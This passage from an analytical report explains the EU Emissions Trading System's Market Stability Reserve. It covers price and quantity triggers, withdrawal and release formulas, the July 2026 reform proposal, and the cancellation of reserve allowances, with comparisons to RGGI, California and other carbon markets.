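The ETS2 reserve starts with 600 million allowances and releases them in batches of 40 million. If demand is strong enough, the price will stay above the €45 threshold after each batch, so the threshold is not a price ceiling.

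The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States, uses the auction price as its trigger. When the price reaches a set level, which was $13 in 2021 and rises by 7% a year, the participating states sell extra allowances equal to up to 10% of the yearly cap. In March 2024 bidders bought all of that year's extra allowances, about 8.4 million, at $16. In the September auction they paid more than $25.

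Unlike the EU systems, RGGI has price triggers on the low side as well. The states sell no allowances below a minimum price, which was $2.38 in 2021. From that year, most of them were also to hold back up to 10% of their allowances if the price would otherwise fall below a second trigger, which began at $6 and rose by 7% a year. They would never sell the allowances they held back, so cheap emissions cuts would permanently tighten the cap. The price stayed well above this trigger, so the mechanism was never used. In 2025 the states agreed to drop it from 2027 and raise the minimum price to $9 instead.

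California's system adjusts supply at four price levels. In 2021 the state sold no allowances below $17.71, offered extra ones from a reserve at $41.40 and again at $53.20, and promised to sell as many as companies needed at $65, which made that price a true ceiling. All four levels rise each year by 5% plus inflation. The state has to spend the money from sales at the ceiling on an equal amount of emissions cuts elsewhere.

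California's minimum price has reduced supply in practice. In May 2016, when companies had plenty of allowances and doubted that the programme would survive a court challenge, they bought only about a tenth of those on offer. The state kept the rest off the market until demand recovered, and moved some of them into its high-price reserve. The adjustment took place within the auction, so no official had to measure the surplus or vote on a withdrawal.

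| System | Price signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| EU ETS | Six-month average above 2.4 times the previous two-year average | Releases 75 million allowances |
| ETS2 | Above €45 (2020 prices) for two months | Releases 40 million allowances |
| UK | Price far above its earlier two-year average | Governments may release allowances |
| UK | Bids below the minimum auction price | Allowances stay unsold |
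| South Korea | Price far above or below its two-year average | Committee may intervene |
| RGGI | Auction price reaches the upper trigger | Sells up to 10% of the cap as extra allowances |
| RGGI | Bids below the minimum price | Allowances stay unsold |
| California | Price reaches either reserve level | Releases allowances from the reserve |
| California | Price reaches the ceiling | Sells without limit |
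| California | Bids below the minimum price | Allowances stay unsold |

### Price or quantity

A minimum price has an advantage for keeping a cap binding because the price measures scarcity directly, while the size of the bank indicates it only indirectly. In the ten-year example with 90 million allowances in the bank, the price is €6. If the government refuses to sell below €15, companies cut 5 million tonnes a year instead of 2 million, and 30 million allowances stay unsold. The government does not need to know how large the bank is, why companies hold it or what it will cost to cut emissions in year eight.

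But the price also reflects things that have little to do with scarcity. It fell by 35% in a day when the European Parliament rejected backloading in April 2013, although the number of allowances in the market had not changed. Whether a reserve should respond to such a fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to give companies a steady reason to invest in cleaner equipment, supporting the price makes sense whatever caused the fall. If it is instead meant to correct mistakes in supply, a fall caused by political doubt is no reason to withdraw allowances.

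The greater difficulty is choosing the price. Someone has to decide that €15 is right and €6 is too low, and a minimum carbon price looks a lot like a tax. This matters in the EU because environmental laws normally pass by a qualified majority of governments, but measures that are "primarily of a fiscal nature" need unanimity. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice found that applying emissions trading to airlines was not a tax on fuel, partly because nobody could know in advance what an airline would have to pay. A high minimum price would weaken that argument.

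The legal obstacle to a price trigger is probably smaller than it looks. The European Commission points out that Parliament and Council have adopted every amendment to the ETS directive as environmental law. They used the same legal basis for the recent ETS2 change, which includes a €45 trigger. A price can evidently determine how many allowances governments sell without turning the system into a tax. But legislators have only tried triggers that respond to high prices, which make emitting cheaper. A trigger that kept prices up would face more opposition, and opponents would have a reason to challenge it in court.

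The political objection is stronger, and ETS2 supports it, because legislators reopened the price clause before the market had sold its first allowance. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 because most governments and many members of Parliament had asked for them, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes agreement on key safeguards for the new emissions trading system* (2026). Parliament backed its version by 568 votes to 24, as the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the buildings, road transport and additional sectors* records, and its environment committee wanted the mechanism to act faster. Danuše Nerudová, Parliament's lead negotiator, said the revision would "strengthen price stability for citizens", Brussels Signal reported.

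The agreed text keeps the €45 figure and describes the measure as giving citizens more certainty that the price will not exceed that level in the first years. This sounds like a promise, but releasing 40 million allowances cannot guarantee it. The text also includes a request for the Commission to consider whether the measure should continue after 2029. If prices rise well above €45, governments will come under pressure to release more allowances, and each release will loosen the cap.

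A quantity trigger attracts less political attention than a price trigger. Few voters have an opinion on whether 833 million allowances in circulation is too many, and legislators can present the threshold as a technical matter of balancing supply and demand. This is a large part of why the EU could agree on a quantity trigger in 2015, after the Commission's earlier doubts about a price-based reserve.

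Using a quantity as the trigger still doesn't end the bargaining over price, though it makes the public less likely to notice it. In March 2026 EU leaders asked the Commission for a review that would make the carbon price less volatile and reduce its effect on electricity bills. In the consultation for the Commission's July proposal, respondents from industry and the energy sector mostly wanted to change the reserve's settings to make prices more predictable, while environmental and other civil society groups generally preferred to keep them. The proposal included a new way of counting the TNAC, new thresholds and smaller withdrawals. These are all quantities, but the people negotiating them care about how they affect the price.

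Using both kinds of trigger lets each make up for the other's weaknesses, but they can also conflict. When companies expect much tighter caps in future, as in the last row of the ten-year example, they bank many allowances and bid up the price at the same time. Under the EU's rules, the reserve could then withdraw allowances because the TNAC is high while releasing 75 million because the price has risen too fast.

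## Setting the rates of withdrawal and release

Each year the European Commission publishes the total number of allowances in circulation (TNAC), and a formula uses it to set the change in auction volumes from September to the following August. The Commission's 2026 notice gives the current rule.

| TNAC | Change in auctions over twelve months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withdraw 24% of the TNAC |
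| 833 to 1,096 million | Withdraw the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Release 100 million |

The thresholds determine how large a bank legislators accept, and the rates determine how quickly the reserve moves the bank towards that size. Since it began, the reserve has only withdrawn allowances, because the TNAC has not come close to 400 million in that time.

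### Where 833 and 400 come from

The reserve should not shrink the bank to zero, because companies need some allowances for hedging and for cold winters. Legislators therefore needed a range of bank sizes in which the reserve would neither withdraw nor release allowances.

*A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (Aïd, Cannerozzi and Ferrari, 2026) traces the range of 400 to 833 million allowances to the Commission's 2014 proposal. The Commission had consulted companies and other interested groups, and wanted a range in which experience suggested the market could work in an orderly way, but that experience was short. The Commission's figures for phase 2 put the surplus at about 505 million allowances at the end of 2010 and 955 million at the end of 2011. It probably passed 400 million in the second half of 2010 and 833 million in the autumn of 2011. The allowance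 price fell below €10 in the second half of 2011, which is consistent with the upper threshold, but a single episode is weak evidence for a threshold that has governed auctions since 2019.

The 833 million threshold is also less precise than it looks, because it follows from two round numbers. The original 2015 rule withdrew 12% of the TNAC, but only if that came to at least 100 million allowances, which is 12% of 833 million. In 2018 legislators temporarily doubled both numbers, to 24% and 200 million, which left the threshold unchanged. They later extended the doubling to the end of 2030.

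Critics mostly object that fixed thresholds do not suit a shrinking market. In 2019 the cap was about 125% above the upper threshold of 833 million allowances, as Graichen and colleagues point out, so the rule allowed a bank worth a little over five months of new allowances. Sandbag's *EU ETS review* (2026) puts emissions in 2025 at 1,139 million tonnes, and the same threshold would cover almost nine months of that. Hedging demand has probably fallen over the same period. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, argues in *Shooting blanks* (2026) that the thresholds should shrink along with the cap.

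Aïd and colleagues tried to calculate what the thresholds should be. In their model, companies gradually use up the bank, faster in a boom than in a slump, while random shocks push it up or down. The regulator tries to keep the bank small, steady and close to a target, and every intervention has a cost. The best policy is to do nothing while the bank stays within a range, and to add or remove just enough allowances to keep it there when it reaches either end. With numbers chosen to resemble the EU ETS, the two ends of the range are of the same order of magnitude as the reserve's thresholds of 400 and 833 million allowances.

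This is weak support for the exact figures, since an upper threshold of 500 million or 1.5 billion could pass the same test. The model also assumes a market in a permanent steady state, while the EU's cap falls every year. It is more informative about how wide the range between the thresholds should be, which depends mainly on how much demand for allowances fluctuates. Using different thresholds for booms and slumps changed the typical shortage of allowances by less than 1.8% and the volume of interventions by less than 0.6%, so a simple rule with two fixed thresholds loses very little.

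### Removing the jump at 833 million

Until 2023, the reserve withdrew 24% of the TNAC whenever the TNAC was above the threshold. It would have withdrawn nothing at a TNAC of 832 million, but 200 million allowances at 834 million. A tiny error in the count could have decided whether governments auctioned those 200 million allowances. The withdrawal would also have taken the bank well below the threshold, from 834 million to 634 million.

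This never happened, because the TNAC stayed above 1.1 billion throughout those years. Legislators removed the jump in 2023, before the bank got close to it. The reserve now withdraws whichever is smaller, the excess over 833 million or 24% of the whole TNAC:

*withdrawal = min(TNAC − 833 million, 0.24 × TNAC), or zero if the TNAC is below 833 million.*

The two amounts are equal when

*TNAC − 833 = 0.24 × TNAC, so TNAC = 833 / (1 − 0.24) = 1,096.*

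Withdrawing 24% from a bank of 1,096 million allowances leaves 833 million. The reserve can withdraw the full 24% from a larger bank and still leave more than 833 million. From a smaller bank, it withdraws only the amount above 833 million, because taking 24% would leave less than that.

For any other rate, the upper point is 833 million divided by one minus the rate. At 12% it is 833 / 0.88, or 947 million. Legislators have to move the upper point whenever they change the rate. Suppose they cut the rate to 12% but left the upper point at 1,096 million. The withdrawal would drop from 263 million just below that point to 132 million just above it, so a larger surplus would lead to a smaller withdrawal.

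The table compares three versions of the rule, in millions of allowances.

| TNAC | Flat 24% | Rule in force | 12% with upper point at 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 840 | 202 | 7 | 7 |
| 900 | 216 | 67 | 67 |
| 1,023 | 246 | 190 | 123 |
| 1,096 | 263 | 263 | 132 |
| 1,400 | 336 | 336 | 168 |

The smooth version is more sensitive to small changes when the TNAC is between 833 and 1,096 million. In that range, each extra allowance in the TNAC reduces the number auctioned by one, compared with about a quarter of an allowance above it. Correcting the count for airlines would therefore cut the present withdrawal by the full 173 million. If the TNAC were still 1.6 billion, the same correction would cut the withdrawal by only 42 million.

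A simpler formula would have withdrawn a fixed share of the excess over 833 million allowances. Withdrawals would then not jump at that threshold, whatever the share, and the rule would not need an upper threshold. With a share of one half, the reserve would withdraw 95 million allowances in 2026–27. Legislators instead kept the old percentage of the whole bank and added a second formula for the range where that percentage would withdraw too much.

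### The withdrawals so far

The TNAC for 2025 was the first to fall below 1,096 million, as Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reported. The calculation for September 2026 to August 2027 is therefore a subtraction:

*1,023,494,202 − 833,000,000 = 190,494,202.*

Governments withhold 15.9 million allowances a month, down from 23.0 million under the previous year's decision, which cuts the twelve-month total by 85 million. The smaller bank accounts for 30 million of that cut, because 24% of the bank fell from 276 million to 246 million. The other 55 million comes from the switch to the second formula.

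The next table shows every withdrawal since the reserve began, in millions of allowances. The last three withdrawals appear in the Commission's 2026 notice, and the earlier ones in its notices from previous years.

| TNAC at the end of | TNAC | Period of withdrawal | Allowances withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,655 | January–August 2019 | 265 |
| 2018 | 1,655 | September 2019–August 2020 | 397 |
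| 2019 | 1,385 | September 2020–August 2021 | 333 |
| 2020 | 1,579 | September 2021–August 2022 | 379 |
| 2021 | 1,449 | September 2022–August 2023 | 348 |
| 2022 | 1,135 | September 2023–August 2024 | 272 |
| 2023 | 1,112 | September 2024–August 2025 | 267 |
| 2024 | 1,148 | September 2025–August 2026 | 276 |
| 2025 | 1,023 | September 2026–August 2027 | 190 |

The first withdrawal lasted only eight months, so it was 16% of the TNAC instead of 24%. The withdrawals add up to about 2.7 billion allowances by August 2027, in addition to the 900 million from backloading.

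The pandemic year shows how gradually a percentage rule responds. The TNAC rose by almost 200 million allowances in 2020, but the next withdrawal was only 46 million larger than the one before. The rest of the increase stayed in the bank, where later withdrawals could reduce it.

When the bank is below 1,096 million allowances, the formula is meant to bring it down to 833 million, but overlapping withdrawals can overshoot that target. If the rest of supply exactly matched emissions, the 184 million allowances still pending withdrawal at the end of 2025 and the new withdrawal would together leave a bank of 649 million in August 2027. The actual overshoot should be smaller, because supply before withdrawals still exceeded emissions in 2025. A rule that first subtracted the pending withdrawals would have set the new one at 7 million. That would be too little if supply kept exceeding emissions,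 so a better correction would use a forecast, but legislators have kept forecasts out of the formula.

### Why the rule needs auctions

The reserve takes only allowances that governments would otherwise have auctioned. Companies that receive free allowances get the same number as before, while power companies have fewer to buy at auction.

Each country gives up allowances in proportion to its share of the auctions. This applies to the 27 EU members, to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and to the United Kingdom for power generation in Northern Ireland. Until the end of 2030, that share excludes the extra allowances that lower-income members receive for "solidarity and growth". If two countries each have 100 million ordinary allowances to auction and one also has 20 million extra, both give up the same number.

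The withdrawals are large enough to matter to finance ministries. Allowances for delivery in December 2026 traded at €79.11 on 17 July, according to S&P Global. At that price, the 190 million allowances in the current withdrawal are worth about €15 billion. Governments lose less than this because smaller auctions should raise the price of the allowances they still sell.

If a government gave away every allowance for free, it would have to reduce supply by cutting particular companies' allocations at short notice, after they had made plans based on them. Each cut would invite a dispute over who should bear it. Reducing auctions avoids this because no company has a claim to an allowance that the government has not yet sold.

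Even with auctions, a government cannot withhold more than it was going to sell, so a surplus is harder to remove if it appears later, when the cap is lower. In 2019 the reserve took in 397 million allowances, about 38% of the 1,043 million that the Commission had once planned to auction that year. Graichen and colleagues calculate that under the July 2026 proposal, the EU countries' cap in 2040 would be 302 million. If a surplus as large as the one in 2018 built up by then, 24% of it would be more than all the new allowances that year.

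### The July 2026 proposal

In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances held in the reserve but left the thresholds and the withdrawal rate unchanged, as Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices* reported. In July it proposed changing those as well. Parliament and the Council have to agree on the final text, and EU leaders want a deal by the end of March 2027, according to ICAP.

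The proposal halves the withdrawal rate and makes releases gradual from 2028. From 2029 it also lowers the thresholds and the maximum release by 4% a year. The table assumes that each cut is 4% of the previous year's figure. All values except the rate are in millions of allowances.

| | In force | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals begin above | 833 | 833 | 800 | 626 | 510 |
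| Full withdrawal rate applies above | 1,096 | 947 | 909 | 712 | 580 |
| Full withdrawal rate | 24% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Releases begin below | 400 | 400 | 384 | 301 | 245 |
| Largest release applies below | 400 | 300 | 288 | 225 | 184 |
| Largest release | 100 | 100 | 96 | 75 | 61 |

Everything except the rate shrinks by the same percentage, so the formula stays free of jumps. In 2029, for example, the upper point is still the threshold divided by 0.88.

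#### Withdrawing 12% instead of 24%

The Commission argues that the 24% rate has served its purpose now that the bank is smaller, and that withdrawals should be spread over a longer period because the market is shrinking. S&P Global adds that more allowances would stay in circulation for longer, making trading easier. Environmental groups object to this same effect. EEB's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* lists the slower removal of excess allowances as one cause of the chronic oversupply it expects.

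How much the rate matters depends on the size of the surplus. Suppose a shock pushes the bank back up to its 2018 level of 1,655 million, and supply otherwise matches emissions. If we ignore delays and the falling thresholds, the bank would shrink as follows.

| Withdrawals | Bank at 24% (million) | Bank at 12% (million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,655 | 1,655 |
| After one year | 1,258 | 1,456 |
| After two years | 956 | 1,282 |
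| After three years | 833 | 1,128 |
| After four years | 833 | 993 |
| After five years | 833 | 873 |
| After six years | 833 | 833 |

Halving the rate doubles the time needed to remove the surplus, from three years to six. With a bank of 900 million, the reserve withdraws 67 million at either rate, because it takes only the excess.

Graichen and colleagues find that keeping the 24% rate would make little difference to the bank up to 2040, because in their model the bank mostly stays in the range where the reserve withdraws the whole excess. But this result depends on their emissions forecast. They point out that emissions have been lower than expected in the past, and that another such error could create a new surplus, which the reserve would absorb more slowly at a lower rate. The 24% rate therefore works like insurance, and its value is hard to judge from a forecast without a large shock.

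The case for 12% would be stronger if withdrawing too much were as harmful as withdrawing too little. Overshoot from overlapping withdrawals is a drawback of a high rate, but the Commission could reduce it by subtracting pending withdrawals, without slowing the reserve's response to a large surplus.

#### Lowering the thresholds every year

With lower thresholds, the reserve starts withdrawing allowances at a smaller bank. A bank of 800 million allowances would trigger no withdrawal in 2028 but a withdrawal of 96 million in 2035. The Commission wants the thresholds to stay in proportion to the market, and Graichen and colleagues agree that thresholds that change over time would make the reserve more responsive.

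They also show that the upper threshold, falling by 4% a year, would decline much more slowly than the cap. Between 2030 and 2040, the EU countries' cap would drop by 63%, from 826 million to 302 million allowances, while the threshold would drop by 34%. By 2040 the bank could hold about twenty months' worth of new allowances before the reserve withdrew any, compared with about five months' worth in 2019.

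Keeping the 2019 proportion would mean an upper threshold of only about 136 million allowances in 2040. That might be too low, because a small market still needs enough allowances for companies to trade easily, and industrial companies may want larger safety stocks as new supply runs down. According to the findings of Aïd and colleagues, the right width for the band between the thresholds depends on how much demand fluctuates, and those fluctuations may not shrink as fast as the cap. Nobody has a reliable estimate of hedging demand in 2040, so both 136 million and 510 million are guesses.

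Another weakness of a fixed percentage is that the thresholds would fall by 4% a year whichever of the proposal's two possible caps applied. From 2036 the cap would fall each year by 1.7% of its original baseline if the EU can buy enough good international credits, and by 2.7% if it cannot. If the law defined the thresholds as a share of the cap, as Carbon Market Watch's argument suggests, they would adjust to whichever cap applied and to any later change in it.

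The new withdrawal and release rules matter less than the rest of the July proposal. Sandbag estimates that these rules and the correction for airlines would together add 104 million allowances to the surplus in 2040, while the higher cap would add about 1.1 billion. The rule changes and the airline correction partly offset each other, because the lower thresholds remove allowances and the corrected count leaves more in the market.

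#### Releasing allowances gradually

The current release rule has a jump like the one legislators removed at 833 million. A TNAC of 401 million leads to no release and a TNAC of 399 million to a release of 100 million. Under the proposal, the reserve would release only enough to bring the count back up to 400 million, with a maximum of 100 million:

*release = min(400 million − TNAC, 100 million), or zero if the TNAC is above 400 million.*

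At a TNAC of 350 million, the release would be 50 million instead of 100 million, and it would reach the maximum when the TNAC fell to 300 million.

The Commission expects this to reduce the risk of price spikes when the TNAC is close to the threshold. Graichen and colleagues also think it would make releases more predictable. The German environment agency's simulations of the EU's second carbon market (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) support the general idea. In them, thresholds and volumes that changed with conditions avoided sudden effects and spread interventions more smoothly over time.

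The drawback is that companies get less help in a mild shortage. At a TNAC of 390 million, the reserve would release 10 million allowances over twelve months, where the current rule would release 100 million. But if 400 million is the smallest bank the market needs, there is little reason to release ten times the shortfall.

The maximum release is harder to justify than the gradual approach. The Commission chose 100 million allowances in 2014 because that was about 5% of yearly emissions, which past experience suggested would be enough even if demand rose suddenly. The same amount was about 9% of emissions in 2025. In a Sandbag scenario where emissions fall to 273 million tonnes in 2040, it would be 37%, and the proposed 61 million would still be 22%. Carbon Market Watch wants the amount to shrink with the market. CE Delft, a Dutch consultancy, examines whether the fixed amount is still suitable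 in *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve (MSR)* (2026).

The maximum also makes the reserve asymmetric, because withdrawals grow with the surplus but a release is no larger at a TNAC of 50 million than at 300 million. This protects the cap, since releases increase the emissions that companies are allowed. In Umweltbundesamt's simulations, larger or longer releases lowered prices but raised total emissions. But a severe shortage could outlast several releases, and governments would then face pressure to add more allowances outside the rule.

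The reserve might not release allowances for many years. Ďurana, Stagnaro and Andersen (2026), in *Carbon Theatre*, call the 400 million trigger unrealistic while high gas prices hold down fossil fuel use. In one scenario in Sandbag's *EU ETS Reform* (2026), yearly releases begin only in 2037, and in the model by Graichen and colleagues the TNAC stays above 600 million until 2040. If the reserve holds fewer allowances than the formula requires when a release is due, it releases whatever is left.

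## Cancelling what the reserve holds

An allowance in the Market Stability Reserve can return to the market under the release rule. Storage therefore only delays supply, and companies may still emit the same total over the life of the system. Cancelling an allowance lowers that total by one tonne. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled whatever the reserve holds above a set level, a step EU law calls invalidation.

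In the ten-year example, with 90 million allowances banked at the start, postponing the auction of 30 million left the price at €6. Suppose those 30 million instead go into a reserve over the first three years. The government sets a limit on what the reserve may hold, cancels everything above it after year three, and returns the rest in years nine and ten.

| Most the reserve may hold (million) | Cancelled (million) | Returned (million) | Cut needed over ten years (million tonnes) | Price |
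|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 30 | 20 | €6 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | €9 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 | €12 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 50 | €15 |

Every allowance the government cancels adds a tonne to the cuts companies have to make. Raising the limit from 10 million to 20 million brings back 10 million allowances and lowers the price from €12 to €9.

These prices assume that companies expect the stored allowances to return on schedule. If companies already expected never to get them back, cancelling them would hardly change the price. Companies in the EU had reason to doubt that the allowances would return, because the reserve took in so many. By the end of 2024 it had received 2.7 billion allowances in addition to the 900 million from backloading, according to the Commission's April 2026 proposal. At 100 million a year, releasing all 3.6 billion would take 36 years. A company planning for the 2030s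 has little reason to care about an allowance it might be able to buy in the 2050s.

### From a moving level to a fixed one

In 2018 the European Parliament and Council added cancellation to the reserve's original rules, with effect from 2023. The reserve could keep as many allowances as governments had auctioned in the previous year, and any above that number became invalid.

This level moved with the withdrawals themselves, because the reserve takes its allowances from auctions. If the reserve withdrew an extra 10 million allowances during a year, it held 10 million more at the end, and the level for the following January was 10 million lower, so the EU would cancel 20 million more. Half of that extra cancellation only happened earlier than it otherwise would have, since the reserve started the next year 10 million smaller and the next cancellation shrank by the same amount. But tying the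 level to auction volumes made the size of the reserve hard to predict, because those volumes depended on the TNAC from earlier years.

A 2023 law replaced the moving level with a fixed 400 million allowances, which first applied to the cancellation of January 2024. Legislators wanted the size of the reserve to be predictable, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. The drawback is that a fixed level becomes larger relative to emissions every year, whereas the old level would have shrunk with the market because auction volumes tend to fall with the cap. The fixed level equalled about 35% of emissions in 2025.

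The cancellation level, 400 million allowances held in the reserve, is easy to confuse with the release threshold, which is 400 million allowances in circulation.

### About 3.5 billion allowances in four years

| Date | Level | Allowances cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 | Auction volume of 2022 | about 2.5 billion |
| 1 January 2024 | 400 million | about 0.4 billion |
| 1 January 2025 | 400 million | 270,506,086 |
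| 1 January 2026 | 400 million | 269,721,811 |

The European Commission published the number of allowances cancelled in 2025, and the number for 2026 follows from its accounts. The reserve held exactly 400 million allowances after the cancellation of January 2025. It took in 177,877,841 by the end of August and another 91,843,970 by the end of December, yet on 1 January 2026 it held 400 million again. The EU must therefore have cancelled the whole year's intake of 269,721,811 allowances.

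The first two figures are less precise. In its April proposal, the Commission puts total cancellations at 3.2 billion by the end of 2024. That total must include the cancellation of 1 January 2025, because subtracting 3.2 billion from the 3.6 billion that had entered the reserve leaves 400 million. Without the 270 million cancelled in 2025, the total for the first two years is about 2.9 billion. About 2.5 billion of that was cancelled in January 2023, which leaves roughly 0.4 billion for January 2024.

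The Commission's figure for total intake is also larger than the sum of the yearly withdrawals, which was about 2.1 billion allowances by the end of 2024. The other 0.6 billion are probably free allowances left over from phase 3, which the 2015 law also sent to the reserve.

Cancellations so far add up to about three years of emissions at the 2025 rate. They are also almost four times the surplus that the reserve inherited. The Commission puts that surplus at 917 million allowances, the amount by which the bank exceeded 833 million when phase 3 began. The EU cancelled so much more because supply kept running ahead of emissions. If all 3.6 billion allowances had reached the market and emissions had been the same, companies would have held about 4.7 billion at the end of 2024. (Emissions would probably have been higher, because such a glut would have pushed the price down.)

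Since 2024 the reserve has been full at the start of every year, and the EU has cancelled each year's intake on the following 1 January. Withdrawing an allowance in those years in effect meant cancelling it a few months later.

### Raising the level to 700 million

In October 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the national governments rejected the Commission's plan to end cancellation but agreed to raise the level to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026).

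The effect depends on how much the reserve takes in. During 2026 it receives the last eight months of the withdrawal that began in September 2025 and the first four months of the one that began in September 2026:

*183,687,930 + 63,498,067 = 247,185,997.*

The reserve started 2026 with 400 million allowances, so it should hold about 647 million at the end of the year. The EU would cancel 247 million of these in January 2027 under the old limit of 400 million, but none under the new limit of 700 million.

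That gap would close within months. The current withdrawal adds another 127 million allowances between January and August 2027, which would bring the reserve to 774 million. The EU would then cancel at least 74 million in January 2028.

Until the reserve starts releasing allowances, raising the level from 400 million to 700 million can therefore save at most 300 million from cancellation, equal to about a quarter of emissions in 2025. Once the reserve holds 700 million, the EU cancels all further intake, as it did at 400 million. The Commission's version had no limit, so the reserve would have kept everything it withdrew.

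Until the reserve is full, withdrawing allowances from the market only postpones their supply. This changes how much other climate policies, such as closing coal plants early, reduce total emissions.

### The day before the new level takes effect

The old level of 400 million could still apply to the allowances the reserve took in during 2026. Parliament approved the final text on 24 November. According to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*, a machine-written summary of the vote, the new decision enters into force on the third day after its publication in the EU's Official Journal, and the old level applies until the day before that.

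If that day falls after 1 January 2027, the EU should first cancel the full 247 million allowances. If it falls in December 2026, the result depends on whether allowances above 400 million become invalid as soon as they enter the reserve or only once a year.

Past practice suggests that cancellation happens once a year, since the Commission dates the cancellation of 270 million allowances to 1 January 2025. But a sentence in the April proposal fits the other reading better. In it, the Commission urged quick adoption because earlier adoption would save more allowances. If allowances were cancelled only once a year, in January, adoption in June or December would save the same number.

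The drafting history suggests that negotiators wanted to keep the 2026 intake from being cancelled. Parliament's environment committee had proposed a level of 650 million from 1 March 2027, which would have let the January cancellation go ahead at 400 million. The final version dropped the delay, and The Brussels Times reported that Darragh O'Brien, Ireland's climate minister, said it gave industry "immediate flexibility". A cancellation just before the change would remove most of that flexibility.

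The table shows the possible results in millions of allowances. The third row assumes that the reserve has received its allowances for November but not yet those for December, when the new level takes effect.

| | Cancelled by 1 January 2027 | Left in the reserve | Reserve at the end of August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old level stays in force | 247 | 400 | 527 |
| New level from December, one cancellation a year | 0 | 647 | 774 |
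| New level from December, old level applied the day before | 231 | 416 | 543 |
| New level only after 1 January | 247 | 400 | 527 |

The timing may not matter. A reserve that restarts from 400 million allowances can take in 300 million more before the EU cancels any. If later withdrawals fill it to 700 million anyway, the EU will have cancelled the same total on different dates. If withdrawals stop after August 2027, however, the late start will leave the reserve with about 527 million allowances instead of 700 million, a loss of 173 million. Withdrawals could well stop then, because those already under way may be enough to push the TNAC below 833 million.

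### A permanent cut or a stock for shortages

The Commission wants a larger stock because it expects allowances to become scarce from the mid-2030s, as the cap falls. With 400 million allowances, the reserve can make four full releases under the current rule before it is empty. In its April proposal, the Commission argued that cancellation had achieved its purpose, because the historical surplus was gone and supply and demand were back in balance. It added that further cancellation would reduce supply over the coming decades and raise prices "both today and in the future".

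Cancellation may still be needed. Most of the allowances that the EU cancelled came from oversupply in later years, not from the 2012 surplus, and another recession or another round of cheap wind and solar power could produce more oversupply. Without cancellation, the reserve would store that surplus and could eventually return all of it to the market.

The European Commission also played down the effect on prices. In its *Questions and Answers on the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve*, it declined to predict one and said that the proposal had no immediate impact on the market balance. The number of allowances on sale would not change immediately, but the prospect of larger releases in the 2030s can lower today's price. The Commission relied on the same mechanism when it forecast that cancelling allowances would raise today's price.

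The proposal had wide support. In the public consultation, respondents picked raising the level above 400 million more often than any other change to the reserve. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and civil society groups, endorsed the text by 190 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Its *Invalidation of allowances in the market stability reserve* (2026) gives no new reasons and refers to an opinion the committee adopted in 2021. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, and its April proposal does not estimate how many allowances a future shortage would require.

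Alexandr Vondra, a Czech member of the European Parliament, argued on behalf of industry that allowances in the reserve are a safeguard that would be "gone forever" if cancelled. In *Vondra on MSR1 EU ETS*, a statement from the conservative ECR Group, he said that industry needs more time to cut emissions and that the EU created the reserve to stabilise the market, not "to manufacture artificial scarcity".

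This argument has some merit, because a government that keeps an allowance can still cancel it later. But cancellation is less final than Vondra suggests, since legislators can issue new allowances. The higher cap in the Commission's July 2026 proposal would do this on a larger scale. Issuing new allowances takes a new law, however, while the reserve releases allowances automatically, based on the count.

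Parliament's environment committee wanted to limit the stock to protect the EU's climate targets for 2040 and 2050. oEnergetice.cz's *European Parliament committee wants to continue cancelling emissions allowances* (2026) reports that the committee argued 650 million allowances would leave a large enough buffer without the "excessive accumulation" it feared under the Commission's plan. Every allowance the reserve releases permits another tonne of emissions, at a time when the EU intends to have very few left. A stock of 700 million would equal more than two years of new allowances under the cap that Graichen and colleagues calculate for 2040.

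Climate Group, a campaign organisation that works with businesses, and more than 100 companies and investors objected. According to a short summary by the market analysis site AllMind, they warned that ending cancellation could lower the long-term carbon price and make investment in cleaner industry less certain. A steelmaker that has already paid for a low-carbon plant, for example, has reason to object, because it loses part of its advantage when competitors can buy cheaper allowances. Legislators have also added to the uncertainty by adopting three different cancellation levels in eight years.

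Neither side paid much attention to the release rate, which limits how much a larger stock can help. Suppose the reserve first releases allowances in 2037, as in one of Sandbag's scenarios, and then releases the maximum every year.

| Maximum release | A stock of 400 million runs out in | A stock of 700 million runs out in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million a year (current rule) | 2040 | 2043 |
| 69 million in 2037, falling 4% a year (July proposal) | 2043 | 2049 |

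The extra 300 million allowances would only let the releases continue for longer, without making any of the early ones larger. According to Votemap, legislators justified the 700 million level by citing the risk of too little supply in the late 2030s and early 2040s. Under the current release rule, a stock of that size would roughly cover that period. Under the July proposal, 400 million would last until 2043, and the additional allowances would mostly permit emissions in the years just before the EU's 2050 target. A severe shortage in 2038 would call for a larger maximum release, which neither version of the cancellation rule provides.

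Parliament and the governments left room for a compromise between the two aims by agreeing to consider lowering the 700 million level gradually as part of the wider review of the EU ETS. If the level fell by 4% a year from 2029, like the other thresholds in the July proposal, it would reach 485 million in 2037. By then, a full reserve would have lost 215 million allowances to cancellation, even if it had taken in none since 2028. The remaining 485 million would cover maximum releases under the July proposal until about 2044.

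## Predicting how firms respond when the cap depends on the bank

Under a fixed cap, closing a coal plant early does not reduce total emissions, because other companies use the allowances its owner no longer needs, now or later. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed pushes up another.

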